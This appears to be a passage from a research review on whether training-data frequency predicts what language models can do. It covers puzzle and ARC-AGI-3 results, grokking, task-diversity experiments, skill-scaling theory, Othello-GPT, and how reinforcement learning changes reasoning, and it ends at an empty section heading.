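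The frequency explanation also predicts poorly which kinds of puzzle are hard. Sudoku is one of the most common kinds in training text, but GPT-5.2 solved only a third of the Sudoku puzzles. It solved every norinori, a much less familiar puzzle in which the player shades two squares in each region so that every shaded square touches exactly one other. The kinds may differ in difficulty, and Waugh has no human scores for comparing them.

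Models did better when the solution was repetitive, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. Waugh measured repetition by how far a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves that solves each puzzle. This measure explained 38.5% of the variation in success rates, compared with 9.2% for the number of moves.

### Sudoku between April and October 2026

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) compared leading language models with their own small network on three sets of puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard Sudoku puzzles, Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and Snowflake Sudoku is a variant played on a board of joined hexagons. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 puzzles from every set and solved none. In October, three newer models tried 50 from each.

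| Test | All three models, April | Claude Opus 5.5, October | GPT-6 Astra, October | GPT-6.1 Sol, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0% | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Snowflake Sudoku | 0% (different puzzles) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Maze-Hard | 0% | 26% | 26% | 12% |

These two rounds are not a controlled comparison. Davis and colleagues replaced the Snowflake puzzles with new ones from a revised generator, so the Snowflake row can't measure improvement. A score on 50 puzzles can also be off by up to 14 points by chance, although chance can't explain a rise from 0 of 200 to 27 of 50. Differences in reasoning settings may have mattered more. In October, the models ran at high reasoning effort with up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle, but Davis and colleagues don't report these settings with the April scores. In Waugh's test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles without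 extended reasoning and 27.3% with it.

Many of the October failures were unfinished answers. Of the 23 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, it ran out of tokens on 14 and broke a Sudoku rule on only three. In the mazes, the models often found a path that was slightly too long or wrote a row of 29 characters instead of 30. None of these errors seems to come from a tendency to give familiar answers.

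Snowflake Sudoku is a good test of whether models can handle a rare kind of task. Every puzzle has its own randomly grown layout, and the prompt has to explain the rules by listing which cells must differ. The October models solved almost all of these puzzles and only about half of those in Sudoku-Extreme, even though ordinary Sudoku is far more common in text. The Snowflake puzzles are easier, so the higher score does not mean that unfamiliarity helps. But a model that could only do what its training text often demonstrates should have failed at them. A defender of the frequency explanation could reply that Snowflake Sudoku is similar enough to ordinary Sudoku for examples of ordinary Sudoku to help.

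Davis and colleagues also controlled the number of examples. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million parameters, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and their solutions. Afterwards it solved none of 256 new puzzles. Another copy, trained on grids with one empty cell, filled in that cell correctly 98.6% of the time, so the training itself worked. The researchers' own network, with about a thousandth as many parameters, solved 96.5% of new puzzles after training on 1,000. It crosses out digits step by step, guesses when stuck, and starts again after a contradiction, whereas the language model had to write all 81 digits without intermediate steps. Both systems had the same number of examples, so the difference must come from their design and how they used those examples.

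### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player must discover how each game works and what counts as winning. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests models on games it keeps off the web. People with no special experience can solve all of them.

Leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Decoder also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the standard setup. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%.

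On this setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down, and the rest of its reasoning disappears after each action. An adapted setup for OpenAI's models keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of the conversation. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

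The model's training is the same in both setups, so the gap between them comes from what the model can remember during a game. A low score on the standard setup is therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out unfamiliar rules. Comparisons over time are useful only between scores from the same setup, as with the rise from under 1% to 70.3%.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have learned the rules of each game as it played. It kept notes on objects, controls and planned moves in a shorthand it invented. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, because a system that succeeds by trial and error needs many more actions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the results impressive but said nobody knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The games also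 have fixed rules and definite goals, so success on them may not carry over to messier tasks.

### What rapid improvement can show

Anyone who took the zero scores of April 2026 as a permanent limit had been proved wrong by October, as had anyone who forecast that language models would never learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. A single success refutes a claim that something is impossible, whatever caused the success.

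The reason the scores rose is less clear. The amount of web text about hard Sudoku can hardly have changed much in six months, so a frequency explanation that counts only web pages would have predicted little progress. But developers also choose and create training data. Waugh published step-by-step solutions to 62,231 puzzles and suggested using them for training. ARC Prize publishes sample games, which developers could imitate without seeing the hidden ones. Earlier ARC tests encode colored grids as numbers, and some models referred to the right colors although the prompt had not mentioned any, which suggests such training.

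The frequency explanation can therefore account for the rise by assuming that developers made these tasks common in training. But this assumption makes the explanation much less useful for forecasting. A program can generate as many puzzles as a developer wants, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for solving them even if nobody has written out a solution. A puzzle's rarity on the web today is then weak evidence of whether models will be able to solve it next year.

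Researchers could separate the two causes by inventing new kinds of puzzle after the newest models have finished training. They would then give these puzzles to old and new models with the same reasoning settings and token limits. If training on particular puzzles produced the gains, the new models should lead by much less on the invented kinds than on Sudoku. If the models have become better at searching and checking their work in general, the lead should be about as large on both, provided the puzzles are equally hard.

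## Small models trained on data with known frequencies

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Sudoku puzzles were in GPT-6 Astra's training data, so any explanation of its scores depends partly on a guess about that data. Researchers who write all of a small network's training examples themselves know how often each one appears, and they can withhold some examples to test the network on. If the network can only repeat its training examples, it should fail on all the withheld ones.

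### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, they run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this and similar operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn that 6 comes after 5 only from the equations. They trained the networks on a randomly chosen share of all possible equations and withheld the rest.

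In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. It barely improved on the withheld half for 100,000 steps, but was close to perfect there after nearly a million. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

The withheld equations had a frequency of zero in the training data at both step 1,000 and step one million, so frequency can't explain why the network first failed on them and later succeeded. Someone who tested the network early would have found pure memorization, but would have been wrong to call it a permanent limit.

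The networks didn't always generalize, however. With the operation x³ + xy² + y, they only memorized, even when they trained on 95% of the equations, though longer training might have changed this. They also took longer to generalize when they trained on a smaller share of the equations. For an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects, once the share was down to about 25% to 30%, removing another percentage point of data increased the training time needed by 40% to 50%.

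The long delay depends on the setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on similar arithmetic.

### The method inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks adds. They used a modulus of 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It learned to place the numbers on circles, as GPT-J does in ordinary addition. For a modulus P, the method has three steps:

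1. Turn each number into an angle. On dial k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/P, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the angles of a and b by multiplying and combining these cosines and sines.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), and add up its scores from several dials. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

5 + 4 equals 2 with a modulus of 7. On the first dial, 5 is five-sevenths of a turn and 4 is four-sevenths. Together they make nine-sevenths, which is the same position as two-sevenths, or 2. The second dial turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns three times as fast.

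| Possible answer | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network used five dials. Several dials identify the right answer more reliably than one, because wrong answers that score close to the right one on one dial score badly on another. This matters more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer on any single dial scores 0.998.

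Nanda and colleagues also found the neurons that multiply the cosines and sines in the second step, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find such neurons in large models. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five dials from their network's output, its loss rose sharply. Deleting everything except the five dials lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

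Nanda and colleagues measured the dials during training to see what happened during the delay. The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. The dials gradually formed over the next 8,000 passes, although loss on withheld pairs hardly changed. Then the memorized answers faded, and the network rapidly became accurate on the withheld pairs. They attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training program that keeps shrinking the parameters. The dials need smaller parameters than thousands of separately stored sums, so weight decay favors them. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never generalized.

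The training data contained only equations, with no trigonometry. The models that Ruis and colleagues studied could learn to calculate slopes from pages explaining how, but this network's training data didn't explain any method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes another network, which learned multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the network only has to add the exponents to get their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

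These experiments show that the networks do not answer withheld questions by lookup. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a model needs frequent demonstrations of a kind of task, because the tested task made up all of the training data. Testing that claim requires data with many different tasks.

### Variety and repetition

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks. In each task, a hidden list of eight numbers, w, determines an output from eight inputs:

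y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The prompt contains up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, and the network has to predict the next output. Its parameters don't change, so it must infer the task from the prompt. The researchers trained networks on between a few and about a million different lists, then tested them on new lists.

They compared the networks with two ideal strategies. The memorizing strategy assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It averages those tasks with weights proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the task's summed squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The general strategy, ridge regression, estimates the hidden list from the examples without using the training tasks.

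An example with one hidden number, w, which multiplies each input, shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, and the new task is w = 5. The prompt includes two examples, in which an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. The memorizing strategy puts almost all its weight on w = 3, the closest training task, so it predicts 9 for an input of 3. With the researchers' noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates w as (1 × 5 + 2 × 10)/(1² + 2² + 0.25), or 4.76, so it predicts 14.3, close to the correct 15.

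Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing strategy. They did very well on tasks from training and badly on new ones, which they treated as training tasks. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and networks trained on 32,768 tasks did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

Each of these networks was trained on 128 million sequences. This came to about two million sequences per task with 64 tasks, but only about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks. The networks trained on 32,768 tasks were better at new tasks than those trained on 64, although each training task was 512 times rarer.

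Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the network toward memorizing when the number of distinct tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. With more tasks than that, the extra examples moved it toward the general strategy, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Doubling the length of the hidden list roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given that the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with length.

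Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it becomes more complex with each task stored, while the general strategy does not. Their formula based on this trade-off predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The trade-off also explains why a network trained on a moderate number of tasks may first learn the general strategy and later switch to memorizing. This is the reverse of what happens in modular addition, so longer training doesn't always favor generalization.

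The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), networks trained on tasks from a narrow range of directions could solve new tasks inside that range but not outside it. When the training tasks extended about 120 degrees from a central direction, the networks could also solve tasks that pointed almost opposite to that direction.

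Language models also memorize repeated examples without becoming better at new ones. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) put 50 questions from each of five tests into the training data of several models and changed the training objective to strengthen memorization. Accuracy on those questions rose in every model, but accuracy on the withheld questions from the same tests barely changed.

These results mean that forecasters need to count how many different tasks the training examples cover, as well as the examples themselves. A model is more likely to learn a general method from a million different exercises than from a million copies of one exercise, even though that kind of text is equally frequent in both cases.

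### A theory that forecasts ability from frequency

Frequency can still determine which skills a model learns first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as its size and training data grow, while particular abilities may appear suddenly.

The theory assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most useful skills first. It also assumes that the frequencies of use follow a power law. If we rank the skills from most to least used, the frequency of skill k is

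p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. Suppose that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever the model uses it. After the model has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still avoid is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

avoidable loss ∝ p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ∝ 1 / n^α

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then learns a number of skills proportional to N, and its avoidable loss is proportional to 1/N^α. They also assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. In a training set of D examples, skill k appears D × p(k) times, so the number of skills with enough examples is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

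If α is 0.4, for example, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters and about 25 times the data (10^1.4), and removes 60% of the avoidable loss. On this theory, a large enough model with enough data can learn any skill, but rarer skills require more of both.

The researchers tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three positions, specific to that task, contained an odd number of ones. Extra digits at the start of the string identified the task. The most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

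Each network learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on a task stayed level and then dropped quickly, but because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. Once a network had learned a task, it could solve that task for new strings. There are about 10^30 possible strings of 100 binary digits, so the networks were hardly ever tested on a string they had seen.

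The results matched the formulas only approximately. The time to learn a task should have been inversely proportional to its frequency, but the networks learned rare tasks faster than that. Their loss also fell more steeply during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues estimated α as 0.083 from the loss of Pythia models of different sizes, so the frequencies of skills should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To test this, they grouped 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model according to how each depended on the model's parameters. Some groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial tasks, where they knew the true exponent was 1.4, the same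 method gave about 1.1. Most predictions also improved gradually as models grew, so if separate skills exist, a typical prediction depends on several of them.

Later work supports the idea that models learn skills in a predictable order but casts doubt on whether frequency alone determines it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which models first reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was much lower when they measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

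Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, were trained on very different data. Amber's was mostly natural language, while Crystal's included much more code. The orders in which they learned tasks still had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that something besides the frequencies in each model's data affects the order, though the two datasets may have contained the relevant skills in similar proportions. One possible factor is that some skills depend on others. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned tasks that combine two operations, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, no earlier than the operations themselves. Michaud and colleagues had treated skills as independent, which they named as a limitation.

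The smooth fall in loss may not require separate skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measured properties of text to predict how fast loss falls with more data, without fitting any numbers to the models.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This is a better measure than the number of explicit demonstrations. For example, addition helped Claude work out the year of a journal volume in text that contained no visible sum. A search for worked sums would miss this use and underestimate how much practice at addition the training text provides. But nobody has a reliable way to count such uses for a skill that models don't yet have.

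### Withheld openings in Othello

The network Othello-GPT shows what a model can learn from a game's moves without being given its rules. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in lists of moves from random legal games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The data never included a picture of the board.

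Othello has four possible first moves. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one, which cut a quarter of the game tree. The network still chose legal moves almost every time, so it wasn't recalling games. However, many local arrangements of discs in the missing games also arise after other openings, so the boards were less new to the network than the sequences of moves.

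The researchers could also read the contents of the board from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to change the color of a disc, the network switched to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could produce that board. The network was therefore using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the network keeps this board up to date with many narrow rules. For example, a neuron might respond only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighboring squares are occupied. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the network learned the rules of Othello in the compact form that people use. But narrow rules can cover a great deal, because with 64 squares, eight directions and at most six trapped discs in a line, there are at most about 3,000 patterns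 of capture, and each appears in an enormous number of games. The network can combine common patterns on boards it has never seen, as language models combine common parts of sums.

### Written steps outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained networks from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 is the rot-13 cipher, which turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. Each question requires two operations in a row, and the network writes the result of the first before it gives its answer.

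| Operations in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| A combination from training | 100% |
| A new combination of operations from training | 0.01% |
| A combination with one operation missing from training | 0% |
| Only operations missing from training | 0% |

The two scores of 0% show very little. The question doesn't include the meaning of F2, so no general procedure would let a network, or a person, answer it without having seen F2 before.

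The networks scored 0.01% on applying F2 twice, after training on F1 followed by F1, F1 followed by F2, and F2 followed by F1. They wrote the middle string correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer. This is a real failure, because they had seen F2 as a second operation in training, and a network that had learned to apply it to the string it had just written would have succeeded.

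But only three combinations appeared in training, and a network can fit all three by learning a rule for each whole combination instead of learning the separate operations. Applying F1 twice returns the original string, and the other two combinations give the same answer as each other. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, networks also failed at new tasks when they had trained on only a few. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since the training data in both cases had many examples and little variety.

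The near-total failure also depended on which operations were used. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rot-13 with reversing the string, networks got 7% to 9% of the questions fully right on new combinations of operations they knew. The networks quickly learned the missing combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on similar examples, but it could equally mean that the networks had already learned most of what they needed.

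Another of their tests is better evidence that written steps can mislead. Networks trained only to apply F1 and then F2 were asked to apply F2 and then F1. The order doesn't affect the final string, and the networks always got it right. But the middle string they wrote was always wrong, because the networks still applied F1 first, as in training.

After training on four-letter strings, the networks also could not handle strings of three or five letters, and they often added or dropped letters to get back to four. They clearly failed to apply a rule that works for any length, but here too, the training strings did not vary in length.

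Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. The theorem limits how badly a model can do when the difference is small, but doesn't imply that it must do badly when the difference is large. In modular addition, the shown and withheld pairs don't overlap, so Δ is 1. The bound is then more than twice the largest possible loss, yet the network answers nearly all the withheld pairs correctly. A second theorem predicts failure on new tasks, but only by assuming that each new element lowers the chance of success.

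### From tiny networks to large models

A small network can be a counterexample to a claim about all networks. Power and colleagues' networks show that a network trained on examples can do more than return those examples, and Zhao and colleagues' networks show that a network can write correct-looking steps without having a general procedure.

Numbers from small networks are much harder to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because each was a list of eight numbers. They point out that nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks, so we can't say whether a language model has seen more or fewer tasks than the threshold. Its training text may well have enough variety for arithmetic but too little for an obscure kind of puzzle. Larger models aren't necessarily less likely to memorize, either. In the smallest networks Raventós and colleagues tested, adding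 capacity raised the threshold, presumably because the network had more room to store tasks.

Mechanisms found in small models have a better record of carrying over to large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark drew a useful hypothesis about GPT-J from the way tiny networks represent numbers as points on circles, though it does not fully explain how large models add. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual work for a single task, and that large models use many circuits together.

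Failures are the least safe results to extend from small models to large ones. A network trained from scratch on three combinations of operations has learned from nothing else, whereas a large model's training text includes many examples of people applying procedures in sequence. For example, Karmim and colleagues' small models almost never joined two facts that had appeared only separately in training, but Gemini 3 Pro could often join two facts without writing out the steps.

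Zhao and colleagues tried to meet this objection by training two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter tasks, and found similar trends. But even a capable model can learn a narrow procedure from narrow training. A useful control would be to explain F1 and F2 in the prompt, without further training, and ask for the same combinations. If the models succeeded, their failures after training would reflect the narrow data rather than a general inability to follow new sequences of steps.

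The most direct test would be to withhold data when training a full-sized model, and Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for facts. To test a skill, researchers could remove every example of one combination of operations from an open training set while keeping examples of each operation. They could then train several models on the same number of examples, spread over few other combinations for some models and many for others. If variety matters as much as it does in small networks, only the models trained on many combinations should succeed at the missing one. Training several large models would be expensive. The experiment would also cover only pretraining, although researchers use small models for controlled studies of reinforcement learning too.

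## Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

In pretraining, a model learns from text written mostly by people. A reasoning model also learns from text it has written itself. Its developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known results or coding tasks where the code must pass tests. The model tries each problem several times, writing a chain of thought before each answer, and the program scores the answers for reinforcement learning.

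GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

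*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some forms of reinforcement learning do the same thing as pretraining, but on different data. These methods also fit the model to text, but the text consists of the model's own successful attempts and changes as the model improves.

This complicates the frequency explanation, because counts of human text no longer describe what the model learned from. A defender could also count the successful attempts, but nobody could use that count to forecast the model's abilities before training, because it depends on what the model can already do.

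### How a rare kind of solution becomes common

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to determine whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Some training examples gave only the answer, while the others worked through the string, updating the answer after each digit. When a quarter of the examples included these steps, the network pretrained on millions of examples and still did no better than chance when it always chose the most likely next token. A few rounds of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 100% and lengthened its typical response from one token to 50.

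In pretraining, the network needed more than a third of the examples to be long. We can see why by following its choices. Call the share of long examples p. A long answer begins by copying the first digit. A short answer is one digit that the network can't work out in a single step, and it matches the first digit half the time. Once the network has written the first digit, it will continue only if it is more likely to be in a long answer than in a short one that happened to match:

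p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3

Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. If the network samples its answers at random, a quarter of them are long, and nearly all of those are right. The rest are short, and half of those are right. In 1,000 attempts, that makes about 250 correct long answers and 375 correct short ones, so 40% of the correct answers are long. If the network learns to match its correct answers, long ones make up 57% of the correct answers in the next round and 73% in the one after, because the odds of a long answer double each round. Even if only one example in 1,000 were long, nine doublings would raise the share above one-third, provided the network had learned to write long answers correctly.

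The frequency explanation would have been right about this network after pretraining but wrong soon afterward. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behavior in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems. However, they assume that the pretraining text already contains some correct long solutions. If the share of such solutions were zero, doubling it would have no effect, so their result doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can produce a kind of solution that the model never writes.

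### Counting problems solved in many attempts

If a model gets more problems right after reinforcement learning, it may have gained an ability or become more reliable at using one it had. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

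Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, reinforcement learning improved results on the first attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning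 helps a model find solutions more efficiently but gives it no new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did improve results at every number of attempts.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses per problem would solve about 64% of them. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for solutions whose chance of success stayed near zero until the very end, which usually meant the model had guessed. Removing these solutions noticeably lowered the pass@k scores of two small models. But guessing doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. A program also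 can't easily pass a set of tests by luck.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when a rare success counts as an ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model then solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time, and its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 2% to 77%. Wang and colleagues call this a new ability. Yet the original model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,024. So whether we say that training created the ability or strengthened it depends on how many attempts we allow.

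On either description, models do get better at single steps. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Accuracy on the chains closely followed the product of the accuracies on the individual steps.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a base model's output has to change to gain the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. When the only change was to make the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained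 model does, accuracy rose from 10% to 13.2%.

The base model could evidently write most of a solution. But a few decisions can be the hard part, and the base model wasn't good at making them. When the researchers kept the opening word and used the base model's preferred tokens at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

### Solutions that the starting model almost never finds

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the strongest evidence for new abilities. They trained a small network to apply rules for rewriting strings, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", one at a time. The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply one rule per step at the higher levels of difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of 32 problems at the two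 highest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

It did so by inventing shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data never showed a shortcut as a step, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that the shortcuts were valid.

They repeated the experiment by having the language model Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved problems too long for the output limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

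The output limit made these problems so hard for the starting models. Qwen3-4B had solved 39 of 40 circuits when the one-step-at-a-time solution fitted within the limit, so it could probably have solved many of the others with a higher limit. Reinforcement learning taught it to compress a method it already knew, which is a smaller gain than learning to solve problems it couldn't solve at any length.

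The experiment also shows that overall frequency can be the wrong thing to measure. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two networks on datasets with about the same share of steps that shorten a string. These steps tended to follow each other in one dataset and were more scattered in the other. The network trained on the scattered steps developed far fewer shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

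In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles brought the version trained on both methods to at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. Versions trained on only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60%, and none developed the other method. But these runs lasted at most 1,000 training steps, while shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' network became common only after about 5,000. The two setups are too different for a direct comparison, but a method that takes a long time to appear might not show up in a short run.

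Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They pretrained small models on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, increased that number for those problems and for even longer ones. Yue and colleagues had tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers well. On this account, new abilities were least likely to appear on such tasks.

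Problems that a model never solves are still difficult for reinforcement learning because they produce no advantage to learn from. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. However, the method is partly distillation, since the stronger model supplied the missing solutions.

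### New combinations of known operations

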